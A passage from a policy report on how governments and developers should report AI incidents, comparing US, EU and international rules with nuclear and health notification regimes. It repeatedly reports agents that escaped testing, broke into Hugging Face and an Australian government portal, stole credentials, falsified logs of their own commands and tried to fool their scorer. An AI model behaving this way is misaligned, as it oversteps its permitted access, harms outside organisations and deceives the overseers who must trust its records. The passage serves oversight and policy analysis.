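The definitions are also hard to apply early in an incident. If a hacker tricks an agent into attacking a website, the event is not a control incident, because an adversary directed it. But in the first hours, nobody may know whether an adversary directed the agent. In July, Hugging Face suspected that a hostile person might be behind the agents, and only OpenAI's records showed otherwise. A federal process will have to accept reports before anyone knows which definition applies.

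Some of the practices would help a government learn more afterwards. The guidance asks developers to preserve model weights and test environments for investigators, reconstruct what their agents did and keep logs that are hard to tamper with. Such logs matter because some agents in the Hugging Face case falsified records of their own commands. Developers should also plant "canaries", which are decoys that raise an alarm if an agent touches something outside its limits. The guidance also asks developers to share information on control incidents and near-misses with CAISSI and the NSA, and to tell the public, where appropriate, as early as feasible.

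Congress has so far produced only bills. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. According to Buie-Moltz, it includes risk-management requirements, independent audits, incident reporting and continuing assessments. *Congress moves at tech pace* describes the bill as the core of a broader June draft, but with tighter deadlines, an emergency power for the government and an override of state law narrowed to three functions.

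On the same day, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require developers of certain powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, and would let federal officials intervene in an emergency. A Senate bill would require the Pentagon's large AI suppliers to report security incidents within 72 hours, according to The Vanguard USA.

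None of these bills had become law by the end of November. Each of the three state laws lets a developer comply by following a federal standard instead, if the state has recognised that standard as at least roughly as strict. A company that chose this route and then broke the federal standard would also break state law. New York would still receive copies of the reports, but California's law does not require the federal standard to include any reporting to the state. The October practices seem unlikely to qualify, since they are voluntary and set no deadline.

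### Models still in testing under the EU's law

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires companies to report incidents that lead to death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. They must report "without undue delay", which the Act does not define in days. A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines of two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. These deadlines run from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, so they do not limit how long it may take to find out.

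OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the code, according to Punto Informatico. But the models in the summer's incidents were mostly in training or testing, and some legal experts think the Act applies only to models already on the market.

A Commission official replied that the EU would not apply the rules during the test phase, but that the Act applies if a model leaves its test environment and affects the EU market. The official said this had happened with Hugging Face.

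Each side has a good argument. The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and OpenAI did not offer its internal research model to anyone. Calling a break-in a market launch stretches the Act's wording. But the exemption makes sense because a model in a closed laboratory affects nobody outside, and that reason no longer applies once the model is inside another company's servers. The exemption is also harder to defend for the small share of agents that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, if OpenAI was already selling that model in Europe.

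If the Commission's reading prevails, the EU AI Office gains authority over escapes but still gets no warning of them. OpenAI's staff dealt with agents misbehaving inside the company's network on 27 June and 5 July. Under the official's interpretation, the Act did not yet apply on either date.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, less than a month after its enforcement powers began, according to Mondaq. One set went to developers of advanced models and covered security, outside evaluations and monitoring of models on the market. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

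In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents in which their models had reached the internet and broken into other organisations' systems. It also asked whether any EU-based organisation had been affected, according to Newsit, citing Bloomberg. The answer may matter for the argument about the EU market.

Such a request must state its legal basis and purpose and set a deadline. A company that ignores it or gives an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer risks the Act's full fine. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself, require corrective measures and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU. OpenAI wrongly told the Australian government in its first e-mail that there was no sign the model had accessed credentials, and no comparable fine applied.

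The Commission has not opened a formal investigation, although press reports in October described these requests as one. A Commission spokesperson said that it had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Bloomberg's anonymous sources expected it to open a formal investigation in December or January. They also said that the Commission might treat the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research, despite the research exemption. The Commission would then not have to show that the escape itself was a reportable incident, but the companies would presumably contest this approach. A formal case could also worsen relations with Washington, since Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies.

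### Two incidents measured against the definitions

The agents that broke into Hugging Face stole credentials and reached internal data, but nobody died or was injured, and there is no sign of damage close to $1 billion. That rules out three of the four categories in the state laws.

It is harder to decide whether the category on deception applies. Some agents falsified records of their commands, and many wanted to fool the automatic scorer. OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, so the exception for tests that provoke deception might not apply. But the outside researchers found that the agents meant to fool the scorer, not people, and a scorer is not obviously part of the developer's "controls or monitoring". The company would also have to accept that the behaviour showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An official in California concluded that the event fell below the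 state's threshold, and Fischer and Presta write that no breakout so far has clearly met it.

It is less certain whether EU law required OpenAI to report the intrusion. Herbosch considers it reportable, but Fischer and Presta think it arguably falls outside the Act's definition of a serious incident because it caused none of the listed harms. The Commission's guidelines count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents but are not binding. OpenAI reported the intrusion anyway, so nobody has had to settle the question.

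The 20 visa applications from Anthropic's test model fall much further short of the legal thresholds. They hurt nobody, did no known damage and, as far as is known, did not involve deceiving Anthropic. Even if the EU's AI Act applied, they would be hard to describe as a serious incident.

Under the federal guidance, the Hugging Face intrusion is clearly a control incident. Hoefer thinks the visa case looks like one too, because the model crossed from a practice environment into a real government process without being told to. Anthropic could object that 20 unprocessed forms are not "significant". Even if that is right, the case would still be a good example of a near-miss, since the same model with a more complete form might have created a false record about a real person.

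The state laws would apply to an actual catastrophe. If an escaped agent cut off a hospital's electricity and a patient died, the developer would have to report a loss of control, within 24 hours if more lives were at risk. By then the hospital would have told the government about the power cut. The report would still be valuable because it would identify the agent's developer, but the developer could file it only after recognising the agent as its own.

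### Broad or narrow triggers

The Frontier Model Forum (2026), developers' main industry body, defends a high reporting threshold, arguing that not every anomaly, false alarm or near-miss should require a formal report. Such events can matter for safety, but the Forum considers voluntary channels better suited to finding and analysing them. It also warns that very broad legal duties could discourage companies from voluntarily sharing early signs of problems.

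According to Hoefer, *Improving frontier AI incident reporting regimes*, a paper from the AI governance think tank GovAI, recommends extending reporting to near-misses and finding ways to encourage candid, early reports. He adds that near-misses can reveal what repeatedly comes close to failing, whereas an accident shows what failed once.

A broad reporting rule can produce more reports than an agency can handle. If developers carry out a billion test runs a year and one run in a million produces a reportable event, the agency receives 1,000 reports a year. At one day per report, examining them takes about five analysts. If a looser definition catches one run in 10,000, the agency receives 100,000 reports and needs about 450 analysts. It could not read them properly, and a serious warning might go unnoticed for weeks.

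The case for voluntary channels depends on companies using them in serious incidents. On 5 July, OpenAI staff found that agents had taken over an internal service. This was a strong early warning, but there is no public evidence that the company told any government. At the time, no American law or federal guidance had a definition that clearly covered the event. The October guidance now has one, so the next few months will be a fairer test of voluntary reporting.

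The choice of trigger can determine when a report is due and whether one is due at all. Under the actual definition of a critical safety incident, OpenAI did not have to file a report. If the law had instead required reports of control incidents within 72 hours, and the clock had started on 5 July, the report would have been due on 8 July, three days before the agents began to compromise Hugging Face. If the clock had started with the alert of 27 June, it would have been due on 30 June. With California's 15-day limit, the report would have been due on 12 July, during the break-in, if counted from the alert, or on 20 July, after the break-in had ended, if counted from 5 July.

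An earlier report would have given the government a chance to ask why the agents had been looking for a way out, but it might not have prevented the break-in. OpenAI would probably have described a flaw it had repaired, and it restarted its tests on 7 July. An official who read the report on 8 July would have needed the expertise to ask that question and enough influence to have the tests stopped.

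The best reporting rule depends partly on what the reports are for. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) describes systems that collect information from companies, users and victims for several purposes, such as improving products to keep past harms from recurring. A monthly summary of near-misses would be fast enough for that purpose, and officials could look for patterns without opening a file on each event. Officials managing a crisis need far fewer reports, but they need them within hours.

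A law could require an urgent report only when an agent has reached a system outside the company, or when staff cannot confirm that it has stopped. Both facts are easier to establish than a "materially increased catastrophic risk". This rule would have covered the Hugging Face intrusion and the incidents involving the Medicare portal and the visa forms. It would have left the events of 27 June and 5 July for the monthly summary, unless staff doubted that they had contained the agents. Governments would get less early warning, but the number of urgent reports would stay manageable.

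### Speed and accuracy

A report written within a day will contain mistakes, and officials who act on it may disconnect the wrong system. A later report is more useful for deciding who was at fault and what to change. The state laws allow a developer to amend its first report so that officials can get both early notice and a more accurate account later.

However, all three laws only say a developer "may" do so. A mistake like the one about credentials in OpenAI's first Medicare e-mail could therefore stay in an SB 53 report indefinitely. The laws do forbid materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but they exempt statements made reasonably and in good faith, and an honest first report would normally qualify. Requiring companies to correct important errors as soon as they find them would take little effort and would make a short deadline safer.

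If the state laws had covered the Medicare intrusion, California's deadline would have expired on 27 August at the latest, counting from 12 August, and a 72-hour deadline on 15 August. The 12-day difference is useful but small compared with the about eight weeks that passed before OpenAI identified the intrusion.

### Candour and accountability

A good incident report explains what failed, when the company noticed, what its engineers knew and which safeguards did not work. Hoefer points out that the same account is just as useful to a plaintiff, a regulator or a prosecutor. Engineers who expect their words to be used in court will write less, or let a lawyer write for them.

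The state laws protect companies that report incidents mainly by exempting the reports from public-records requests, but their reporting sections do not stop a court from using the reports as evidence. How safe a company feels also depends on who receives its report. In Illinois every report goes to the attorney general, the only official who can sue under the act. New York's office must consider passing reports on to the state's attorney general. In California reports go to an emergency office, which seems better for candour, although that office may pass them on too.

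American aviation goes further in separating learning from punishment. Pilots can report their own mistakes in confidence to NASA, which has no power to punish them. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty, except for crimes and accidents. An AI law could copy this by keeping prompt reports out of court while still allowing the underlying logs as evidence. A company that reported late or hid something would lose the protection.

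There are good reasons to be careful with such protection. Pilots risk their own lives when they make errors, so they already have a strong motive to avoid future ones. When a developer's agent breaks into another organisation, others bear much of the harm, and the threat of a lawsuit may be one of the developer's few incentives to pay for better monitoring. A company could also rush to report an incident mainly to obtain the protection.

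Secrecy also weakens accountability. In California, even legislators may receive reports with trade secrets removed, and companies commonly use the trade-secret label to withhold information about their models, according to CalMatters (2025). Starting in 2027, the public will get a yearly summary that combines the incidents and leaves out the companies' names. If a year has only one or two incidents, the summary will either reveal which company was involved or contain almost no information.

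The organisation that an agent has broken into may hear nothing either, because none of the three state laws requires a developer to tell it about a critical safety incident. Other laws might entitle a hospital to hear about stolen patient records, but not necessarily about an agent that read its source code and left files on its server. The Super Intelligence Force has told companies to work with the organisations they affect, which is sensible, but there is still no stated penalty for refusing.

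## Passing information between governments and international bodies

Under California's law, developers report incidents to a state agency, but the law does not require that agency to tell any other country. A company's warning can therefore reach one government without reaching others that need it.

Most governments would have to wait for such a warning from abroad. Wilkinson and colleagues write that the US and China together spend more on AI than the rest of the world. Most developing countries have no frontier developers and depend on American or Chinese technology. France has Mistral and Canada has Cohere, but the known incidents of 2026 involved models from American companies. That may partly reflect which companies have searched their records and published the results.

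### How another country could find out

The quickest route is for the company to tell the foreign government directly, because the company knows the most about its own system. But the company chooses whom to tell, and it will probably first tell the governments of large markets that can fine it. OpenAI reportedly told Washington and Brussels about the Hugging Face intrusion quickly, but took weeks to tell Australia about the Medicare break-in.

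Small countries want more leverage over AI developers. On 23 November 2026 the UN and Barbados co-hosted a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. Prime Minister Mia Mottley agreed there that a developer should pay if its agent hacked a Barbadian bank, and that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off the developer's models in an emergency, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). She wants the switch to be a condition of sale. It would help against a faulty product that Barbadians were using, but it would not have helped Australia, because the Medicare agent ran in OpenAI's own research environment and reached the portal over the open internet.

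The developer's home government can share information the company can't, such as classified test results and intelligence, and has the legal power to demand more from the company. It may also withhold information to keep an advantage. The WannaCry ransomware spread through a Windows flaw that the US National Security Agency had reportedly exploited for years, and the agency told Microsoft about the flaw only after someone stole its tool. Since 2021, Chinese rules have required companies to report newly found software flaws to a ministry within 48 hours, and Microsoft has suggested that state hackers benefit. A government that learned of a dangerous capability in a domestic model could also be tempted to keep it secret for its own advantage.

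Officials may also be unable to share a warning without revealing how they got it, or may not want to embarrass a company whose exports matter to their country. Even if they share it, other governments may not believe them. When the US forced Anthropic to take its two newest models offline in June, the dispute increased European distrust of American dominance in AI just before a G7 meeting, SecurityWeek reports. If the US now warned its allies about a model, some would wonder whether the danger was real or the warning reflected the president's displeasure with the company.

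A country can also rely on its own detection if it has the capacity. High-income countries have 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have six, according to the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill (Global Issues, *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond*, 2026). Even a good team, like Hugging Face's, may be unable to tell whose agents it is dealing with.

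### The nuclear convention of 1986

In other fields, too, governments have known about a danger before their neighbours did. A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded at 1.23 a.m. on 26 April 1986. Two days later, contamination on a worker's shoes set off an alarm at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden. The Swedes ruled out a leak of their own, worked out from the wind that the radiation came from the Soviet Union, and asked Moscow, which at first told them nothing. The Soviet announcement came that evening, about 68 hours after the explosion. Secrecy explains only part of the delay. Local officials had first told Moscow that the reactor was intact, so the Soviet government was itself misinformed in the first hours.

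Five months later, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. Chatham House attributes the success of those talks partly to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which already existed and gave governments a place to negotiate. The convention works as follows:

1. The duty begins when an accident releases radioactive material, or is likely to, and the release could cross a border and matter for another country's radiation safety.
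2. The state responsible for the facility must "forthwith" notify the IAEA and the countries that may be affected, and say what happened, when and where.
3. It must then send what it has on the cause, the size of the release, the weather and its protective measures, and keep updating this.
4. The IAEA passes the notice on to its other members.
5. Every party names a contact point that is available at all hours.

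The convention requires states to report the "assumed or established" cause, so a state may not wait until it is sure. That is a better rule than the one OpenAI followed with Australia. The duty also covers accidents that have not yet released anything. But the convention sets no specific deadline beyond "forthwith", excludes accidents with nuclear weapons, lets the state judge whether the threshold is met, and sets no penalty for failing to notify.

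States have seldom had to use the convention, because few accidents since 1986 could have affected other countries. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, the IAEA passed on what Japan told it, but its own later report described early communication with Japan's official contact point as difficult. Communication improved after the agency's head travelled to Tokyo and liaison officers followed. An official contact point is evidently of limited use when its staff are overwhelmed or don't have the facts.

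In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across much of Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive substance that does not occur naturally. The amounts were too small to endanger anyone in Europe. No country admitted to a release or gave notification under the convention. Scientists who compared the measurements with wind patterns traced the cloud to the southern Urals, where Russia has a large nuclear reprocessing plant, but Russia denied that the plant was the source. Other countries still learned roughly what had happened and where, because they had their own instruments.

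### The health regulations and the first weeks of COVID-19

The International Health Regulations of 2005, which bind 196 parties, give a national authority 48 hours to assess a report of an urgent health event. The authority must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of the assessment if the event meets at least two of four criteria: it is serious, it is unusual or unexpected, it might spread internationally, or it might lead other countries to restrict travel or trade. The authority must always notify the WHO of a few diseases, such as smallpox.

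Unlike the nuclear convention, the regulations also provide for cases where a government says nothing. The WHO may use unofficial sources, such as news reports and messages between doctors. It must then ask the government to verify the information, and the government has 24 hours to give at least an initial reply. If the government refuses the WHO's offer to work together and the risk is serious enough, the WHO may share what it has with other countries.

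The WHO needed this power at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. On 31 December 2019, its office in China found a public statement by Wuhan's health commission about a cluster of pneumonia cases, and its staff saw a report on an international mailing list for disease outbreaks. The WHO asked Chinese authorities for information on 1 January. They replied on 3 January, about a day later than the regulations allow, and reported 44 cases.

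Important facts about COVID-19 were slow to become public in January 2020. Chinese laboratories had worked out the virus's genome by about 3 January, but it did not become public until about 11 January. Chinese officials confirmed on 20 January that the virus was spreading between people. The WHO's emergency committee met on 22 and 23 January but could not agree on whether the outbreak was an international emergency. The WHO declared one on 30 January.

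In a 2020 modelling study in *Nature*, Lai and colleagues estimated that China could have had 66 percent fewer cases by the end of February if it had introduced its restrictions one week earlier, and 95 percent fewer if it had introduced them three weeks earlier. These figures are an upper limit on what better notification could have achieved there, because earlier information would not automatically have led to earlier restrictions.

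Governments had the WHO's warning about COVID-19 by 30 January 2020, when there were 98 known cases in 18 countries outside China. Many waited until March to act. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which reviewed the pandemic at the request of the WHO's members, called February 2020 a lost month.

Governments can also suffer for reporting quickly under the regulations, a weakness that AI rules would probably share. In November 2021, South Africa promptly told the WHO about the Omicron variant, and within days many countries had banned flights from southern Africa. If the US or Chinese government warned other countries about a model from one of its own companies, customers abroad might stop using all of that company's products.

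### Missing facts or weak institutions?

Chatham House derives four conditions for governing well after a crisis from the financial crisis of 2007–08, WannaCry and COVID-19, which it chose because the responses to them differed in kind. The conditions, which fit the financial crisis best, are that all the major powers suffered, institutions already existed, officials understood what was going wrong, and a few of those officials had the authority to act.

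The paper's main example of success is the response to the financial crisis, although it acknowledges that this is disputed. More than $2 trillion in asset value disappeared. Central banks and finance ministries made emergency loans, guaranteed banks and bailed some out. Later reforms gave regulators more data and early-warning systems, but poorer countries had little say in the new rules.

In the 2008 financial crisis, officials seem to have only partly understood what was going wrong. They knew how panic spreads between banks, but they often did not know which banks had the worst losses or who owed money to whom. In September 2008, the Irish government guaranteed the debts of the country's main banks because it believed they were solvent, largely based on what the banks had told it. They were not, and rescuing them cost about €64 billion. Ireland had not consulted its neighbours, which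 then had to reassure their own savers. Missing information made the crisis worse and some responses very expensive. Governments could still act because they had central banks, money and the power to guarantee nearly everything.

Missing information contributed much less to WannaCry. Microsoft had released a patch two months before the attack, and the NHS's digital agency had told hospitals to install it. The attack still hit more than a third of NHS trusts and cost the service £92 million, with losses of around $8 billion worldwide. During the attack, British companies and the new National Cyber Security Centre shared information informally and, in Chatham House's judgement, effectively. The paper attributes the lack of international reform afterwards to the fact that no institution had jurisdiction or a prepared procedure. The main information failure was the NSA's secrecy about the flaw.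 If the agency had told Microsoft years earlier, many more computers would have been patched.

In the COVID-19 pandemic, late information did most of its damage in the first three weeks of January 2020, when the outbreak might still have been contained. Between February and mid-March, governments had enough information to act and were mostly responsible for the failure. Chatham House points to a WHO without enforcement powers, experts whose advice had become political, and governments that blamed each other and competed for vaccines. The effects of late information are hard to separate from these political problems, since China's slow disclosure in January gave other governments a reason to distrust it for years afterwards.

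Chatham House expects lasting reform mainly after crises in which the problem is undeniable, all major powers suffer roughly equal harm, technical experts are respected, and ways to coordinate already exist. An AI crisis could easily resemble COVID-19 more than the financial crisis. Its origin might be disputed, there would be a particular company and country to blame, and the harm might fall mostly on countries that had no part in building the system.

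### What would be harder with AI

The Soviet state ran the reactor at Chernobyl, and Chinese authorities ran the hospitals in Wuhan, but a government that wants to warn others about an AI agent usually has to hear about it from a private company first. An international deadline for governments to warn each other therefore covers only the delay after the company reports. In the Medicare case, for example, a deadline for the US government to warn Australia would not have started until OpenAI told US officials.

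It may also be unclear which government has to give the warning. An American company's AI agent could run on a rented server in Ireland and break into a hospital's computers in Kenya. The nuclear convention covers the activities of companies under a state's "jurisdiction or control" as well as the state's own. A similar AI rule could bind the US because the company is American, and Ireland because the server is there. Such a rule would not help much if an unknown person had downloaded an open-weight model, since the developer would have no logs of what that person did.

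Radiation and viruses leave physical evidence that many countries can examine independently. Dozens of European stations measured the ruthenium, and nobody could have altered all their readings. But the best evidence of what an AI agent did may be in a single company's logs, which agents can falsify, as some did in the Hugging Face case. A rival government could also claim that the logs were forged, or release forged logs of its own.

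A developer could partly remedy this by publishing the server addresses its agent had used and the files it had left behind, so that each government could search its own networks for them. Cyber agencies already exchange this kind of information. It reveals little about the model itself, and recipients can check it without trusting the sender. Publication of the coronavirus genome similarly allowed laboratories abroad to design their own tests within days, without waiting for samples from Wuhan.

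Speed is the hardest difference to deal with. Under the health regulations, a notice can lawfully arrive 72 hours after a national authority first hears of an event. The Hugging Face break-in lasted about two days, and an agent could cross several borders in minutes. A warning to every government could also carry a risk that a radiation warning doesn't, because some recipients might exploit any unrepaired software flaw it describes.

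### Promises and duties in late 2026

No treaty requires a government to tell others about an AI incident as such. The table compares the two older systems with arrangements that could apply to AI.

| Arrangement | What it covers | Duty to notify others? |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear convention (1986) | Radiation that could cross a border | Yes |
| International Health Regulations (2005) | Possible international health emergencies | Yes, to the WHO |
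| EU's NIS2 cybersecurity directive | Serious cyber incidents that affect several member states | Generally yes, within the EU |
| Finnish and Norwegian call (September 2026) | Shared reports of serious AI incidents | No |
| Paris Call (November 2026) | Early warning of serious AI incidents | No |
| UN framework | Proposed common approach to AI risk | No |
| Network of AI institutes | Joint work on testing | No |
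| China's emergency planning | Response to AI incidents inside China | No |

The binding duties would apply to an AI crisis only if it had effects that they cover. If an AI agent disabled a reactor's cooling system, the country with the reactor would have to warn its neighbours about the radiation. If the agent's developer were in another country, the nuclear convention would not require that country's government to tell the neighbours anything, even if it knew that the same agent was inside other power plants.

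An affected country could try a more general argument based on the Corfu Channel case of 1949, in which the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for failing to warn British warships about mines in its waters. A government that knew an AI agent under its jurisdiction was attacking another country might have a similar duty to warn. No court has applied this reasoning to AI, and a ruling would come years after the emergency.

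The Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, and the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* on 21 September. It asks governments to set up ways to share reports of serious incidents, and asks UN members to consider a new institution that could set standards and bring states together when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the call is not binding and does not specify those thresholds. By 20 November, 32 states and the European Commission had signed. The US and China were not among the first signatories, although senior officials from both countries had pledged further talks on AI safety the day before the launch, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*.

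*Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (News, 2026) reports that Støre compared the proposed institution to the IAEA. The IAEA inspects nuclear sites, which requires states to let foreigners in, and passes on accident notices, which requires little more than a staffed office and an agreed form. Wilkinson and colleagues think China cannot accept outside access to confidential model weights and training processes. China could join a notification system without granting that access.

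Both states and companies have signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which President Emmanuel Macron announced on 9 November. The first signatories were the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands and the heads of ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Hugging Face, according to Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026). The US treasury secretary took part in the meeting, but the US did not sign. China, Google and Meta did not sign either, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Two weeks later, Macron said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed.

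The signatories promised to strengthen early warning and the notification of serious incidents, including cyberattacks and possible losses of control. They will only study whether to create a dedicated mechanism for international cooperation, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026). Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that the French announcement sets no timetable or penalties. Compared with the nuclear convention, the published commitments lack a precise trigger, a deadline and a named recipient. OpenAI, for example, has promised to help build a warning system but not to notify the Dutch government if one of its agents breaks into a Dutch hospital's computer systems.

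Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he agrees with everything in the declaration but expects it to fail without regulators to follow it up (*Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?*). He is probably right about a company under pressure to stay silent, but the declaration may still be useful outside a crisis. Signatories agreed to publish non-sensitive test results in a common format and collect them in a public repository, so before an emergency a small country could look up what a model can do. Governments also plan confidential channels for whistleblowers, through which they could learn what a company has withheld.

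The call covers "serious cyber and AI control incidents", and governments will have to agree on which incidents count. US agencies had published a definition of a control incident three weeks earlier. If the signatories adopted that definition, a report written for the US government could go to the French or Canadian government with little rewriting.

In Bridgetown on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged member states to develop a framework for managing AI risk within a year, with independent oversight, and said that more openness about serious incidents and near misses would help countries learn from one another, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The elements he listed include common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements and help for countries that cannot afford to apply them. It is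 unclear whether the transparency requirements would include prompt notice of incidents. The next day he told the Security Council that the companies that build AI systems must also be held accountable, Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports.

Gill had said beforehand that countries could use the framework to build their own safety systems, and that it was "not a treaty" or regulation. That makes it easier for the US and China to accept, but it also means a government could join and still not disclose an incident. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to take the proposal further.

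The AI security institutes have the most technical expertise of any of these groups. Their international network grew out of a 2024 statement in Seoul (published by the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan). In it, governments declared an intention to cooperate on the science of AI safety, which "may include" sharing information about models' risks and monitoring safety incidents. The institutes' staff know one another and could probably explain a technical warning to their ministers, but the statement does not oblige any institute to pass one on. An institute that tests a model under an agreement with its developer may also have promised to keep the results confidential.

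China has gone further than most countries in treating AI as a possible cause of national emergencies. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes how the National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. In September 2025, the country's cybersecurity standards committee issued guidelines for providers of generative AI. The guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and set out what to do in each of four phases: prevention, monitoring and early warning, response, and recovery.

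Zhang and colleagues consider the preventive part underdeveloped because existing measures mostly address harmful content and ordinary security problems. They recommend that regulators require developers to test for catastrophic risks and decide in advance what they will do if a model becomes dangerously capable. They use "emergency" for something much worse than the incidents of 2026, such as help with weapons of mass destruction or a model that escapes and copies itself.

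All of this planning is domestic. Chinese rules in force since November 2025 give companies only hours to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities, so the Chinese government might hear about an intrusion by a Chinese developer's agent sooner than the US government would hear about one by an American developer's agent. Other governments would benefit from this faster reporting only if the Chinese government shared the information with them.

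## Emergency channels and response plans agreed in advance

By late 2026 many governments and companies had promised to warn each other about AI incidents, but few of the promises specified who would call whom, how soon, or what the person who answered could do. In a crisis, officials would have to work this out while an agent was still running. Governments and companies could settle most of it beforehand with little effort.

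### How a working channel would operate

Each developer and each government should name a duty officer who answers at any hour, plus a deputy, and the two sides should make regular test calls. The developer's officer needs permission to send a warning without waiting for lawyers or executives. The two sides need a line that does not run through the developer's network, because an AI agent inside its e-mail system could read or alter a warning about itself. In July, OpenAI's agents gained administrator control of one of the company's internal services. A fake call could trick a government into shutting something down, so officials should call back on a number agreed earlier.

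Both sides then need the same scale of severity. For cyber incidents, Hodgson, Clark-Ginsberg and colleagues (2022), in *Managing Response to Significant Cyber Incidents*, a report for the Rand Corporation, suggested that governments and companies plan together what information they will need and how they will decide that a significant incident has occurred. A simple scale for AI agents might look like this:

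| Level | What has happened | First message | Who hears next | Who can act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An agent broke a limit inside the company, and staff have confirmed that it stopped | In a monthly summary | The AI security institute | The company |
| 2 | An agent reached an outside system, or staff cannot confirm that it stopped | Within an hour | The affected organisation and the national cyber agency | Duty officers, who can have the work paused and warn other likely victims |
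| 3 | An agent is active in several organisations or countries, or threatens an essential service | At once, by phone | Crisis staff, ministers and partner governments | A minister or a named deputy, who can order a particular model or group of servers shut down |

A one-hour reporting deadline has a precedent in US guidelines, which gave federal agencies an hour to report cyber incidents to the cybersecurity agency CISA, according to *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024). A company can meet such a short deadline if its first report is allowed to be incomplete. The company then numbers later versions and sends each correction to everyone who received the original, so that nobody acts on withdrawn information.

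From level 2 upwards, the company stops deleting logs, saves a copy of the model and asks its cloud provider to preserve its own records. It also sends the government a "hash" of each log, a short code calculated from the file that changes if anyone edits it. The hash does not reveal the log's contents, but investigators can use it months later to check that the log has not changed since that day. They cannot use it to tell whether an agent falsified an entry before the company calculated the hash, so they still need the victim's logs. If saving evidence would delay stopping the agent, the company stops the agent first.

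Every message lists everyone who received it. In the example of the agent on rented servers, Canada and Japan hesitated because neither knew what the other had heard. A single message that names both as recipients removes much of that doubt. O'Brien and colleagues recommend something similar within a government, where a report would go to a whole working group at once and each agency would know which others to work with.

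The officials who receive a message also need the authority to act on it. Many countries would need new legislation to grant the powers in the last column of the table. The UK institute, for example, cannot even demand a document.

### A model first message

Suppose a developer discovers one afternoon that its agent has entered a hospital group's booking system. Its first message could contain the following:

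| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Status | Incident 14, version 1, level 2, provisional |
| Sender | Duty officer's name and call-back number |
| Times | Agent entered at about 11 a.m.; staff noticed at 2.10 p.m.; message sent at 2.50 p.m. |
| What happened | An agent in a training run entered a hospital group's booking system |
| Model | Internal-only; other copies are running on servers rented from one cloud company |
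| Still active? | This agent stopped at 2.30 p.m.; staff are checking the other copies |
| Systems reached | One confirmed, and possibly a supplier's server |
| Passwords and keys | Not known; treat them as stolen |
| How to recognise the agent | List of server addresses and file names attached |
| Action requested | Hospital group: replace passwords. Cyber agency: search for the listed addresses |
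| Effect of a shutdown | None on customers, who do not use this model |
| Evidence | Logs saved, hashes attached |
| Also told | Hospital group, cloud company, cyber agency |
| Next update | 5 p.m., even if nothing has changed |

The company can fill this in without knowing why the agent did it. "Not known" is an acceptable answer. For the question about passwords, it would have been more useful to Australia than the first e-mail, in which OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials.

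O'Brien and colleagues list what a report on a dangerous capability should contain, including a full account of the tests run on the model and the computing power used to train it. Compiling all that would take too long in an emergency. But their list also includes the location and provider of the computers used in training. If an agent is running, the first message should include the location and provider of the computers it is running on, because a cloud company can switch servers off.

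If OpenAI and Australia had used such a channel for the Medicare intrusion, national bodies could have known by about 13 August. That would have removed nearly all of the 38-day delay after detection and cut the total delay from 92 days to about 55. No channel could have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI found the intrusion. Reducing that delay requires better monitoring inside the company.

### What Chatham House recommends

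Wilkinson and colleagues want developers to expand emergency channels with national governments and build others around industry associations. These would include energy, mining and telecommunications companies, since a shock to their supply chains could also affect AI. Companies would join international task forces and agree in advance on "red lines" that, once crossed, would lead them to shut down models or distribute patches together.

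They also ask companies to share information that has no implications for national security or competition, such as methods for explaining models, uses that benefit the public, and interpretations of data protection law. Such information would be of little use to a minister in the first hours of a crisis, when most of the useful facts are sensitive for security or competitive reasons.

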